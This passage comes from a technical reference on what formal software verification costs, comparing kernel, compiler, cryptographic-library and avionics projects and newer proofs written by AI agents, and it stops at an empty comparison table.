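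In 2015, researchers at MIT verified a file system called FSCQ. A computer can lose power halfway through writing a file, so they had to specify what happens in a crash as well as the state before and after each operation. They gave every procedure an extra condition describing what the disk may contain if the machine stops partway through, and proved that recovery restores a state the specification permits, even after several crashes in a row. This guarantee is stronger than ordinary functional correctness, but it requires a longer specification and a model of how disks behave. It also depends on the Haskell compiler and runtime, because the verified code runs as a Haskell program.

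Anvil has the smallest effort figure in the table, about 2.5 person-months for one controller. A controller is a program that compares a computing cluster's actual state with the state its operators requested and tries to make them match. Anvil's developers used Verus to prove that the controller eventually brings the cluster to the requested state and keeps it there. Ordinary correctness proofs often don't show that a program eventually reaches its goal. However, Anvil's proof doesn't cover everything the controller does along the way, so the property it establishes is neither stronger nor weaker than full functional correctness.

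Even a small controller needs a large specification, because its correctness depends on the rest of the cluster. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel et al., 2025) contains 849 proof tasks extracted from verified Rust systems. Tasks from Anvil's controllers came with 2,037 lines of specification on average, against 498 across the whole set, because they involved a model of the entire cluster. A team that reuses that model and Anvil's library for reasoning about time can hope to need only months of work, but a team that has to write its own should expect to need much more.

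*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* reports that Amazon took four years to replace the engine that decides whether each request to its cloud is allowed. The effort split evenly between three kinds of work: specification, proof and code; compilation; and testing and validation. The new engine had to behave exactly like the old one, and it was three times as fast when it went into production in early 2024. If a research paper counts only specification, proof and code, a production version of the same system could take three times as much effort. Similarly, about 40% of the total effort on Atmosphere went into unverified parts.

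### Compilers

A compiler translates source code into machine code, and a bug in it can produce machine code that violates properties proved about the source. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the program it produces behaves only in ways the source program allows. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) reported 42,000 lines of Rocq and 3 person-years of work. About 5,900 of those lines (14%) were the compiler itself. The total later grew to around 100,000 lines and 6 person-years as the compiler gained optimizations, a verified parser and support for more processors.

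This guarantee is as strong as functional correctness of a kernel, but its specification consists mainly of precise definitions of C and assembly language, which any compiler project would need and other projects can reuse. The guarantee does not cover source programs whose behaviour C leaves undefined, such as one that writes past the end of a buffer, so compiling the faulty `append` function with CompCert guarantees nothing about what happens on overflow.

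Leroy also saved effort by leaving some of the hardest code unproved. An unverified program uses complicated heuristics for register allocation, the step that decides which values stay in the processor's fast storage, and a small verified checker rejects the result if it is wrong. Yang and Hawblitzel used the same idea in Verve, where a separate checker inspected the C# compiler's output so that they did not have to trust the compiler.

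CakeML, a compiler for a dialect of the programming language ML, has a stronger theorem than CompCert in one respect. Its developers ran the compiler on its own source inside the proof assistant, so the guarantee covers the machine code of the compiler that users run. CompCert's users have to trust the tools that turn its Rocq development into a working program. CakeML's cost is hard to estimate because several research groups have extended it for more than a decade, often while studying something else.

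CompCert's benefits to its users are easier to establish than what they paid for it. When researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with randomly generated programs in 2011, they found wrong-code bugs in every mainstream compiler they tried, but none in the verified part of CompCert. MTU, a German engine maker, adopted CompCert for software that controls emergency generators in nuclear power plants. It used the proof as evidence when qualifying the compiler with regulators, and the software's calculated worst-case processor load fell by more than a quarter. That gain matters because developers of safety-critical software often turn optimizations off to keep the machine code easy to check, and aircraft makers have had similar reasons to consider CompCert. MTU still had to provide evidence for the steps outside the proof, such as assembling and linking, and CompCert's commercial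 users also pay for a licence.

### What made some projects cheaper

Automated verifiers may explain part of the low figures for Atmosphere, Verve and Anvil, which all used them. They clearly reduce the amount of proof people have to write. Verve's lowest layer needed only two or three lines of annotation per instruction, about a tenth of seL4's ratio. Fast checking also helps. Yang and Hawblitzel could recheck the whole layer in under five minutes, so they redesigned features in days rather than months, and halfway through the project they replaced the design of the system's calls. Atmosphere checks in 15 seconds on a modern laptop. Interactive proofs are not always slow to check, though. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* reports that the Nitro proof, then about 250,000 lines, could be checked in half an hour on a laptop.

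Machine time can also replace labour. Chen and colleagues compared Atmosphere with VeriSMo, a security module for confidential virtual machines that another team verified with Verus. VeriSMo has 2 lines of proof per line of code and takes 61 minutes to check on one thread, while Atmosphere has 3.3 lines and takes three and a half minutes. VeriSMo's developers let the solver run longer so that they could write fewer hints. Chen and colleagues also consider VeriSMo a simpler program, so the tool settings probably explain only part of the difference.

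The clearest evidence comes from page tables designed for proof in two Rust kernels, Atmosphere and NrOS. A page table maps a program's memory addresses to physical memory. Both teams used the same verifier to prove nearly the same property of nearly the same code, so proof length is a fair measure. The NrOS proof took 5,329 lines for 400 lines of code, while Atmosphere's took 2,168 for 496. A page table is a tree, and the NrOS proof follows it level by level. The Atmosphere team kept the proof's record of who may access each node in one flat collection, so a single statement could cover all the nodes. Proving that adding one mapping leaves the others unchanged took about 200 lines in NrOS and 30 in Atmosphere.

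Verifying a narrow property can take very little human work when the design suits it. *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (2025) describes a tool that inspects machine code and accepts only programs that stay inside an assigned region of memory. Earlier versions let unsafe programs through because some permitted instructions changed registers in ways the developers had not expected. The developers redesigned the tool and its proof together, and then had to write only about 20 lines by hand. The proof shows that no accepted program can read outside its region. It doesn't show that the program does anything useful, because a sandbox doesn't need to guarantee that.

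Narrow interfaces help for much the same reason. Amazon's engineers moved scheduling, resource allocation and other decisions out of the Nitro Isolation Engine, leaving a component that only checks and carries out requests. The abandoned Hyper-V proof targeted about 100,000 lines of C. According to Gu and colleagues, the team verified only 20% of the code, and only against rules about individual functions and data types.

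A project that reuses verified code costs less because an earlier project has already paid for part of the work. The Ironclad project verified cryptography, a device driver and several applications, about 7,000 lines in all, in roughly 3 person-years, or $130 a line. This was possible because it built on Verve, which had reused garbage collectors from an earlier project. Reuse also saves work within a single project. Atmosphere's second version took two people eight months, while the third, which kept half the code, took one person four months and added new features. A first project should therefore budget for at least one rewrite, and papers tend to emphasise the later version, which took less work.

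Teams willing to accept a weaker guarantee can spend less still. *Converos* reports checking 12 concurrency modules of a Rust kernel and finding 20 bugs, including data races and deadlocks. The work took four person-months, or $100,000. It used model checking, in which a program explores the possible states of a simplified model, and then tested whether the real code follows the model. This can find faults that ordinary tests miss, but it covers only the cases that the model includes and the tests exercise. The CertiKOS team's proof for its locks holds for every ordering of events, so an estimate should list the two costs separately.

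## Comparable projects: cryptographic libraries

More people run verified cryptography than any other kind of verified code. Firefox, the Linux kernel, Python and many of Amazon's services contain some. *Project Everest* (Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2026), a retrospective by the team that wrote much of this code, explains why cryptography suits proof. A cipher or a signature scheme has a short mathematical definition, and its code is small enough to verify. Programmers optimize that code heavily because it limits the speed of whole applications, which makes it easy to get wrong. A tiny flaw can break the security of everything that depends on it.

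Cryptographic libraries differ most clearly from kernels in having short specifications. seL4's abstract specification has more than one line for every two lines of C. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) reports about one line of specification for every six lines of code in its work on SymCrypt, Microsoft's main cryptographic library. Published standards also rarely change, and every library implements the same ones, so one proof can serve many products and a verified implementation can replace an unverified one.

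The table lists answers to the five questions for the projects with a usable figure. Project Everest produced HACL\* (a library in C), ValeCrypt (its counterpart in assembly) and the Windows parsers.

| Project | Verified code | Property proved | Effort | What the figure covers | Still trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACL\* and ValeCrypt | 135,000 lines of C and assembly | Functional correctness; branches and memory addresses do not depend on secrets | 245,000 lines | Specification, code and proof | Verifier, solver, translator to C, C compiler, processor models |
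| Windows network parsers | 30,000 lines of C | Memory safety and correct parsing | 5,000 lines | Descriptions of the message formats, but not the tool that turns them into code | The same tools |
| SymCrypt | 16,700 lines of Rust | Functional correctness; no crashes | A few dollars a line, about $50,000 | AI usage for the proofs, but no staff time or tools | Rust compiler, translator to Lean, models of processor instructions |

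### Project Everest

Microsoft Research started Project Everest in 2016 with Carnegie Mellon University and INRIA, the French computing institute. The team planned to spend five years building verified replacements for the software behind HTTPS, the protocol that secures web traffic. An internal Microsoft programme paid for extra developers, interns and visitors on top of the researchers' regular support.

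Twenty-five people signed up at the start, at different levels of involvement, and about 70 eventually wrote papers or built core infrastructure. Ahman and colleagues give no total for effort or money. If the first 25 people each spent between a quarter and all of their time on it for five years, the project took 31 to 125 person-years, or $9 million to $38 million at the assumed rate. This is a guess, but even the low end exceeds the 22.7 person-years spent on seL4.

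Much of the effort went into tools. The team wrote its code in F\*, a language in which the solver Z3 does most of the proof, and kept changing the language during the project. The source is now 1.3 million lines, of which HACL\* and ValeCrypt make up less than a fifth. Reasoning about pointers was especially expensive. One team member needed more than six months, or about $150,000 of work, to verify a doubly linked list, a data structure taught in introductory programming courses. Most cryptographic code works on plain arrays and avoids this problem, so its costs are a poor guide to the cost of verifying schedulers or drivers, which use pointers heavily.

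The parts that reached users were small and separate. Firefox's security library includes about 17 algorithms from HACL\*. The Linux kernel uses the project's code for Curve25519, a widely used method of agreeing on keys, and Python adopted the project's hash functions after a security flaw in its earlier code. The most unexpected success was a tool that generates verified parsers, the code that reads incoming messages. Since 2021 these parsers have checked the headers of every message passing through the network layer of Microsoft's cloud. Many of the message formats had no written specification, so the team worked out more than a hundred message types by reading and testing the existing code.

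The team never got to HTTPS itself. Its proof for the TLS handshake, in which two computers agree on keys, stayed on paper. Microsoft used the unverified handshake in early versions of a networking library and later replaced it with its own. (Another group has since completed a proof of a TLS 1.3 implementation in Rust, using tools from Everest.)

EverCrypt, which puts HACL\* and ValeCrypt behind one interface, had mixed results. It detects the processor's features and picks the fastest implementation, and the proof guarantees that every choice gives the same answer. No outside user has asked for that feature, since most already had their own detection code. Users wanted a few files they could copy into their own source tree, in C that their engineers could read.

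### One multiplication, from standard to product

ML-KEM is the main standard for key agreement designed to withstand quantum computers. It calculates with whole numbers modulo 3329, keeping only the remainder after division by 3329. The specification of multiplication fits on one line: given `a` and `b` below 3329, return `a × b` modulo 3329.

The code multiplies by a precomputed constant instead of dividing. Division is slow, and it can take longer for some numbers than for others, so an attacker who measures the time may learn a secret. The Rust function below extends a simplified example routine from Ho and colleagues.

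```rust
const Q: u64 = 3329;
const R: u64 = 1_290_168;   // 2^32 divided by Q, rounded up

fn mul(a: u64, b: u64) -> u64 {
    let x = a * b;
    let quotient = (x * R) >> 32;
    x - quotient * Q
}
```

Shifting right by 32 bits divides by 2³², so `quotient` is roughly `x / 3329`. Subtracting that many multiples of 3329 should leave the remainder.

The SymCrypt team verifies such code by first running two tools, Charon and Aeneas, which translate it into an equivalent function in Lean. Rust's rules about which part of a program may change a piece of memory let Aeneas leave memory out of the translation. The engineer or an AI agent then has to prove that no multiplication overflows 64 bits, that the subtraction never goes below zero and that the result is the right remainder. The original routine only reduces numbers below 6,658, and for those Lean proves all three properties automatically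 after two lines of instructions.

The proof fails for `mul`. The product of 3277 and 3265 is 10,699,405, which is one less than 3214 × 3329. Because the constant is rounded up, `quotient` comes out as 3214 instead of 3213, and the subtraction gives −1 instead of 3328. Fewer than one pair of inputs in 600 triggers the fault, so a short random test could easily miss it. Testing all 11 million pairs would find it, but testing every pair isn't possible with Curve25519's 255-bit numbers. Shifting by 40 bits, with 330,282,857 as the constant, is accurate enough for every product.

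Proving a single multiplication correct takes little effort, and most of the work is in the code around it. ML-KEM multiplies inside a number-theoretic transform, a method for multiplying polynomials quickly. One transform takes 896 multiplications, each feeding into later ones, so the proof has to track how large every intermediate number can get. The production code also handles several numbers at once with special processor instructions, which differ between Intel and ARM chips. The team's first proof of this layer took about six months, while it was still building its tools.

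The special processor instructions need precise descriptions. The team has written about 130, copying most of them line by line from the manufacturers' manuals into Rust so that it can test them against real processors. It assumes the other 11 without proof. People have to check these descriptions and compare the formal version of the ML-KEM standard with the original text. The formal version has 308 lines, compared with 2,349 lines of Rust and about 36,000 lines of theorems and proofs.

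SymCrypt's C interface is unverified, and so is its protection against timing attacks, which the team tests on the compiled program instead. HACL\* provides stronger assurance against timing attacks because it gives secret numbers a special type, and the verifier rejects any code that divides them, branches on them or uses them as a memory address.

### Proof by hand and proof by template

Engineers usually write the fastest code in assembly, which is laborious to prove correct by hand. The Everest team verified OpenSSL's implementation of AES-GCM, the encryption method behind more than 91% of secure web traffic. The code mixes encryption, authentication and memory fetches to keep the processor busy. One team member spent two days convinced that it failed in a corner case before finding an invariant that showed it was correct. The team later wrote a cleaner version and verified a set of transformations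 that turn it into the fast one. This took a third as many lines of proof, and tuning the code to each processor made it up to 27% faster than OpenSSL, though nobody has deployed it yet.

Each additional processor family required a new model of its instructions and a set of routine rules for reasoning about them. Ahman and colleagues admit that this work reduced enthusiasm for supporting new platforms.

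Amazon uses the same approach in s2n-bignum, a library of hand-written assembly routines for arithmetic on large numbers. Its engineers use the proof assistant HOL Light to prove that each routine's machine code is correct, so nobody has to trust a compiler or an assembler. The disadvantage is that Intel and ARM chips need separate routines and proofs. According to Ho and colleagues, the ML-KEM code in AWS-LC, Amazon's general cryptographic library, has proofs of functional correctness for core assembly routines, but the C code is only proved to be memory-safe and free of integer overflow. Full proofs of the assembly make sense because it is the hardest part to review by eye.

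With a template, one proof can cover many programs. HACL\* has a single implementation of HKDF, a method for deriving keys, that works with any suitable hash function. The code and its proof take about 100 lines, and each version for a particular hash function takes one more line. The team also used templates to write code that works for any number of parallel calculations, so supporting ARM after Intel only required adding the ARM instructions. In the most extreme case, Noise\* covered 59 key-exchange protocols with about 40,000 lines, fewer than 700 per protocol.

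Fiat-Crypto, a tool from MIT, applies this idea to the arithmetic behind elliptic curves such as Curve25519. A 255-bit number doesn't fit in a 64-bit register, so programs split it into pieces, typically five of 51 bits each. Multiplying two such numbers gives 25 partial products. Curve25519 works modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19, so the part of the product above 2²⁵⁵ is multiplied by 19 and added to the rest. Other curves use other moduli, and a 32-bit processor needs more, smaller pieces.

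Programmers used to write the multiplication code for each modulus and word size by hand. Fiat-Crypto includes a Rocq proof that one general multiplication method is correct for any modulus and any suitable way of splitting the numbers into pieces. The user chooses the modulus, the number of pieces and the word size, and the tool generates specialized code that the general theorem already covers. Adding a new curve therefore takes a choice of parameters and some machine time. BoringSSL, Google's cryptographic library, uses the generated code.

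Templates help only with programs of the same family. Fiat-Crypto doesn't help with AES, and even for an elliptic curve it covers the arithmetic but not the whole signature algorithm. Designing a template also takes rare expertise. Ho and colleagues write that product engineers distrust generated code because they fear they won't be able to maintain it. The Everest team reduced this problem by making its generated C look handwritten, but that took years of work on the translator.

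### From Rust to Lean with AI agents

The SymCrypt team took the opposite approach and verified the Rust code that product engineers had written, changing it as little as possible. The work began without AI, but agents now write nearly all of the proofs. Adding an algorithm, including formalizing the standard and writing the code, takes about a week of an agent's time and a few days of human review. In a June 2026 talk, Lean's developers quoted Ho as saying that the team verifies code faster than it can write it.

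Ho and colleagues estimate that verifying the code from scratch costs a few dollars per line of Rust on average, though the cost varies widely between algorithms and AI models. The price is falling quickly. On seven hard proofs, Claude Opus 5 was about 2.5 times cheaper than the earlier Opus 4.8, and it was the only one of three models tested to finish each proof in a single session.

Shorter proofs do not explain the low cost. SymCrypt has about 11 lines of theorems and proofs per line of code. HACL\* has roughly 2 lines of source per line of output, and its templates turn a single proof into many near-identical C functions.

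The price per line excludes the engineers' time, the years of earlier work on Aeneas and the 29,000 lines of Lean that support the proofs. About 7,400 of the 16,700 verified lines are experimental code that SymCrypt doesn't distribute. But the verification work uncovered mistakes. In an existing implementation of FrodoKEM, a more conservative alternative to ML-KEM, a function that compares two arrays shifted a number by 8 bits instead of 16, so it could treat different arrays as equal. This defeated a check that protects the secret key. An agent also found a fault in SymCrypt's SHA-3 code and suggested a one-line fix, though the product team had found the same fault by testing.

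A smaller project, funded by the Ethereum Foundation, gives a more cautious picture. It concerns zero-knowledge virtual machines, which run a program and produce a short certificate that the run was correct, so others can check the result without rerunning the program. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) reports on eight pieces of this software.

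One of them combines two values of a polynomial, *f*(*x*) and *f*(−*x*), with a random number β. The result is one value of a polynomial half as long:

(*f*(*x*) + *f*(−*x*)) / 2 + β · (*f*(*x*) − *f*(−*x*)) / 2*x*

The first term keeps the even powers of *x* and the second keeps the odd ones. The team proved that the code computes this formula, and that none of its 13 arithmetic operations overflows as long as the square of the modulus fits in 64 bits. However, the proof covers a simplified version, which the engineers wrote because the tools couldn't translate the production function. We have to rely on the engineers' judgement that the two versions match.

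AI provers did less here than in SymCrypt. In February 2026, one of them proved two of six theorems about another function, in the version translated with a tool called Hax. The other four were still unproved when Klaus and colleagues wrote their report in May. People had to find the loop invariants and connect the code to the right mathematical facts. By September, the SymCrypt team was leaving the loop invariants to its AI agents. The difference may come from newer models, or from the libraries and instructions the team had prepared for them.

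This project also gives something close to a market price. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*, a page by the company that did the work, describes a typical first engagement as two engineers working for four to eight weeks on a single function or small module. At the assumed labour rate, that is $46,000 to $92,000, much more than SymCrypt's cost for an entire algorithm. The comparison is not quite fair to the company, because a new customer is also paying for it to isolate the code, agree on a specification and write a report.

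### The cost of one more algorithm or platform

| Method | One more algorithm | One more platform |
|---|---|---|
| Proof by hand | Months of expert work; about six months for ML-KEM's transform alone | New code, a model of the processor and a new proof |
| Template | About a line for a variant that the template covers; a new template for anything else | New parameters, or a set of instructions to plug in |
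| AI agents | About $6,000 to $15,000 | Descriptions of the new instructions, which people check; agents write the proofs |

The dollar range for AI agents assumes three dollars a line for AI usage and four days of review at the assumed labour rate. The low end is for HMAC and HKDF, with 371 lines of Rust, and the high end is for the signature standard ML-DSA, with 3,352. The range applies only to a team that already has tools as good as SymCrypt's and experts who can review a cryptographic specification.

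Templates still cost less where they apply, and agents can write their proofs too. Writing proofs by hand has become hard to justify for new code. Existing proofs are still worth keeping, because s2n-bignum and HACL\* have been in use for years.

Most companies that run AI models need only standard algorithms, and verified code for these is already free to use. Their main cost is integration, which can require changes to the proofs. Before Python could adopt HACL\*, the developers had to change both the library's code and its proofs to handle running out of memory, a case mostly missing from its original model.

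## Comparable projects: avionics and certified software

The teams described so far could have released their software without a proof, as most of their competitors do. Companies that write software for airliners need a regulator's approval before release, which requires a large body of evidence. They already spend more on checking code than on writing it, so a proof can pay for itself by replacing some of the checking.

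### What the standard requires

Regulators judge aircraft software by DO-178C, a standard that replaced DO-178B in late 2011. Each piece of software has a level from A to E, depending on the harm its failure could cause. The descriptions of harm below follow Captronic's *La preuve formelle dans le développement logiciel embarqué* (2015). The testing rules come from *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), and DO-178C kept them.

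| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft | As for B, plus MC/DC, explained below |
| B | Serious damage, possibly some deaths | As for C, plus both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Failure of vital equipment | All high-level and low-level requirements; every statement |
| D | Disturbance to the safety of the flight | All high-level requirements |
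| E | None | Nothing |

High-level requirements state what the software does, and low-level requirements describe each function in enough detail to code from. Engineers have to trace every requirement to code and tests, and all code back to a requirement. They write the tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests ran. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that nobody needs. Tests written from the code don't count, because they can't reveal a requirement the programmer forgot.

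MC/DC stands for modified condition/decision coverage. It requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a warning should sound if an aircraft is too low or too slow:

```c
if (low || slow) sound_warning();
```

| Test | `low` | `slow` | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | yes |
| 3 | false | false | no |

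Tests 1 and 3 differ only in `low`, and tests 2 and 3 only in `slow`, so together the three achieve MC/DC. Weaker rules let mistakes through. Test 1 alone runs every statement, and tests 1 and 3 together produce both outcomes, but all of these tests would still pass if the programmer had forgotten `slow`. One test with both conditions true and another with both false would pass even if the programmer had written "and" instead of "or".

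MC/DC of a decision with *n* conditions takes at least *n* + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues cite airborne code with decisions of 36 conditions or more. For 36 conditions, MC/DC takes at least 37 tests, while testing every combination would take about 22 years at 100 tests a second.

Full MC/DC doesn't guarantee correct code. The four tests suggested for `append` at the start of this reference achieve full MC/DC, because each decision in that function has a single condition, but they miss the overflow. DO-178C also requires tests with abnormal inputs, which would catch the overflow only if someone thought to try a completely full buffer.

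*A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, describes an industry survey in which many developers considered MC/DC exorbitantly expensive. But in five airborne units that Hayhurst and colleagues cite, 81% of about 20,000 logical expressions had only one condition, and for those MC/DC requires nothing beyond the Level B rule. This may partly explain why Afuzion, a consultancy, denies in its guide *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* that the step from Level B to Level A is the biggest jump in software cost.

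### What the evidence costs

Few companies publish what they spend on certification. The best figure is in *Formalise to automate*, where Airbus engineers Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues put verification at about 70% of the cost of developing avionics software. That is about $2.30 on verification for every dollar spent on the rest of development. The figure is first-hand, but the paper doesn't explain how Airbus calculated it, and it was written to argue for a new process.

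Other figures have weaker support. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, write that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development. They took this figure from a NASA call for research proposals, where NASA had reason to stress the problem. Hilderman (2014), a certification consultant, says in *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification* that DO-178B raised certification costs by only 20 to 40%, but the abstract doesn't state the baseline. Both figures could be true if Hilderman's baseline is a project that already followed an earlier standard.

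None of these sources gives a cost per line or per requirement, so an estimator can use only the ratios. seL4's specifications and proofs took about five times as much effort as designing, writing and testing the kernel, a ratio between Airbus's and NASA's. The comparison makes seL4 look slightly better than it should, because avionics spending also covers certification documents that the seL4 team did not have to write.

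### How a proof replaces a test

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, allows a proof to replace some tests. Brown, Delseny and colleagues explain that the group that drafted it wanted to make formal methods a recognized approach. Before DO-333, a company had to persuade the authorities to accept an alternative method, as Airbus did for its first proofs.

Measuring how much code the tests ran makes no sense for a proof, which runs no code. Moy and Ledinot describe four checks that DO-333 requires instead. For `append`, they would work as follows:

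- Engineers prove every requirement and justify every assumption, such as the assumption that callers keep `used` below `cap`.
- They show that the requirements specify a result for every input. The specification of `append` has one case for texts that fit and one for all others, so it leaves no gap.
- They show that each output depends only on the inputs named in the design.
- Reviewers look for code that no requirement calls for, especially code that can never run. They have to do this by hand, because no practical tool can find all of it.

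Engineers usually prove properties of the source code, so the budget also has to cover showing that those properties still hold in the compiled program that runs on the aircraft. One way to do this is to use SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for proof, whose contracts can also run as checks. Military Embedded Systems describes running the integration tests once with the contracts switched on and once with them off, then comparing the outputs.

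The company must also qualify the proof tool by showing that it gives the expected results on representative cases. Under older processes, engineers repeated this for every combination of options and computer, and some projects had to keep obsolete machines running. Airbus now runs the qualification tests automatically.

### Airbus

Since 2002, Airbus has used proof in place of some unit tests, which test one function at a time. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, describes the first tool, Caveat. During design, an engineer writes each function's low-level requirements as a formal contract. After a separate step produces the C code, Caveat tries to prove that the code meets the contract. Airbus used this method for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport.

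Moy and Ledinot report that these proofs take less effort overall than unit testing, even counting the extra analysis of the compiler's output. They attribute most of the gain to easier maintenance but give no figure for it. Their co-authors include an Airbus employee and staff of companies that work on the tools.

Brahmi and colleagues give an example of such a contract from a driver for hardware that copies memory without the processor's help. One function reports whether a copy has finished. Its contract requires it to read the device's status register exactly once and to return "busy" if the busy bit is set, "error" if only the error bit is set, and "OK" otherwise. The design numbers the register's bits from the left, while the code selects them with a mask that counts from the right, so a programmer could easily choose the wrong bit, but the proof would then fail. The tool proved the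 correct version automatically. For the whole component, engineers wrote 22% of the design, code and verification data by hand, and tools generated the rest.

The method has since spread to all of Airbus's new in-house avionics software. *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2019) covers three products with about 60 developers and 3,315 C functions. The developers proved 98.5% of the functions and tested the rest. About 10% needed someone to write a loop invariant, and only 75 needed a person to finish a proof interactively. The 230 assembly routines still needed unit tests.

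These proofs are easy partly because they cover one function at a time and ignore the behavior of the functions it calls. Souyris and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses faults in which one function relies on something another doesn't provide. Unit proofs also avoid whole-program invariants, which took most of the effort on seL4's first proof. In 2009, Souyris and colleagues knew of no cost-effective way to prove that a whole avionics program meets its requirements. Airbus therefore still tests complete programs on the real hardware, which also helps find faults in the hardware.

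Every developer takes a 12-day course before starting. For 60 developers working 220 days a year, that is 3.3 person-years, or about $1 million at the assumed labour rate. The training costs roughly $300 per C function on these three products, though the developers can also use it on later products.

Airbus has published less about its savings. It aimed to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. Brahmi and colleagues had not met that target by their 2018 progress report. They expected a 50% saving but had no firm measurements. According to the 2019 slides, the expected benefits had appeared and the projects kept to schedule, but some modules needed more redesign than planned.

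A long-lived product can also outlast its proof tool. Caveat became obsolete, and *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson, 2017) describes the work to move Airbus's proofs to Frama-C between 2010 and 2017. Airbus has also adopted CompCert, the verified C compiler, so that properties proved of the source code hold for the machine code. This removes the need for the comparison of source and compiled code that Level A usually requires.

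Airbus can analyse whole programs for a narrower property, the absence of run-time errors such as division by zero. It uses Astrée, a tool that calculates the range of values each variable in a C program could take. If an index always lies between 0 and 9 and the array has ten elements, every access is safe. The ranges are approximate, so Astrée can raise false alarms. Souyris and colleagues report almost none on programs of 500,000 lines, but only after specialists had tailored the tool to one family of control software.

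### Dassault and other projects

Dassault, which makes Falcon business jets, has published the clearest account of costs and savings. Its flight-control code comes from a graphical model, in units of about 50,000 lines. Engineers have to show that a few hundred assertions, mostly limits on the values passed to library functions, hold even when the inputs are abnormal. Dassault judged that testing abnormal inputs would be expensive and inconclusive, so engineers analysed the assertions by hand, which took about a person-month per release.

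Dassault began experimenting with proof for this job in 2004. A specialist spends about a person-month setting up the analysis in Frama-C. Range analysis proves about 85% of the assertions, and solvers prove the rest. The checking team can then rerun the analysis on its own until the algorithms change significantly. At the assumed rate, the set-up costs $25,000, or 50 cents a line. Proof saves nothing on the first release and about $25,000 on each later one. The cost is low because the property is narrow and Dassault did not have to pay to develop Frama-C from scratch.

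In 2012 NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins, an avionics maker, to apply three kinds of formal method to a flight guidance system. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* presents the results as examples of the evidence companies could submit for certification. It does not cover a complete certification and gives no costs. *Software Model Checking Takes Off* (Miller, Whalen and Cofer, 2010) describes Rockwell Collins's work on tools that automatically translate the models engineers already draw into a form that proof tools accept.

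Tokeneer, a SPARK project, is a small but complete system that controls entry to a secure room. The US National Security Agency hired the British company Praxis to build it in the early 2000s. Praxis reported 260 person-days for about 9,900 lines, including requirements, a formal specification, code, proof and testing. At the assumed rate, that is about $355,000, or $36 a line, far less per line than any kernel. Praxis proved that the code had no run-time errors and kept certain security properties, but did not prove full functional correctness.

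HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, provides evidence about the value of proof but no comparable cost figure. One of its projects, described by Potts and colleagues, set out to build a complete system for a military drone on top of seL4. The engineers later gave professional attackers control of a non-critical part of an unmanned helicopter's software, and the attackers could not reach the flight controls from there.

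| Project | Verified code | Property proved | Effort | What the figure covers | Still trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus, three products | About 3,265 C functions | Each function meets its contract | 3.3 person-years, $1 million | Training only | Proof tools, behaviour of called functions, hardware |
| Dassault, flight control | About 50,000 lines | Values stay in range; no run-time errors | 1 person-month, $25,000, $0.50 a line | Setting up the analysis | Frama-C, compiler, stated input ranges |
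| Tokeneer | 9,900 lines | No run-time errors; some security properties | 260 person-days, $355,000, $36 a line | The whole development | SPARK tools, compiler, unverified support code |

### The thousand-dollar line

The best-known price for conventional security certification is $1,000 per line of code at EAL 6, the sixth of seven Common Criteria levels. Trustworthy Systems uses it to estimate that certifying a kernel of seL4's size by a traditional process would cost $8.7 million. Potts and colleagues use it to argue that proof is cheaper. Both call it an industry rule of thumb without citing a source.

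They also disagree about what the figure covers. Trustworthy Systems applies it to certification, while Potts and colleagues apply it to design, implementation and certification together. Both groups have ties to seL4, so they have an interest in a high figure for the alternative. The comparison also depends on the labour rate. At the assumed rate, seL4 with all its later proofs comes to $1,080 a line, without any certification. Even so, level 6 provides weaker evidence than seL4's proofs, because it requires only a semi-formal model of the design. For a real budget, a quotation from an evaluation laboratory would be much better than the figure they cite.

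### What a proof replaces in a budget

Companies in a certified industry should compare the cost of a proof with the cost of the work it replaces. Suppose a component costs $300,000 to design and write. If verification takes 70% of the total cost, as at Airbus, it costs another $700,000. A $500,000 proof that replaced all of that verification would save $200,000. If it replaced only half, it would add $150,000 to the total. Whether a proof saves money depends heavily on how many tests the authorities let the company drop.

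An AI company usually has no such bill to reduce. If it spends $50,000 on testing a similar component and keeps those tests, the same proof adds its full $500,000 cost. The company has to justify that cost by the breaches and faults the proof would prevent, which are much harder to price than a test campaign. It also can't use the aircraft industry's spending to measure what the evidence is worth. Graydon and Holloway note in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether the standards themselves work, although aviation software has a good safety record.

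If an AI company's customers, such as defence agencies, require certification, the company should ask the evaluator which tests and reviews a proof would replace before setting the budget, and count only those as savings.

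## What proofs cost when AI agents write them

People wrote nearly all the proofs whose costs appear so far. SymCrypt was the exception, but its cost of a few dollars a line excluded the engineers' time. A more complete estimate is possible for a project at MIT, because its two researchers, Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich, published their agents' usage records along with the result. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* puts the cost of verifying the 6,657-line xv6 kernel at less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, or about 45 cents a line, plus some rented machines. Adding the researchers' time and pricing the AI usage at list rates raises the cost to between $30 and $43 a line, compared with $910 a line for seL4, including its tools.

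In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, reported proofs that cover far more code but establish a much narrower property. The table compares the two projects on the five questions.

| Project | Verified code | Property proved | Effort | What the figure covers | Still trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
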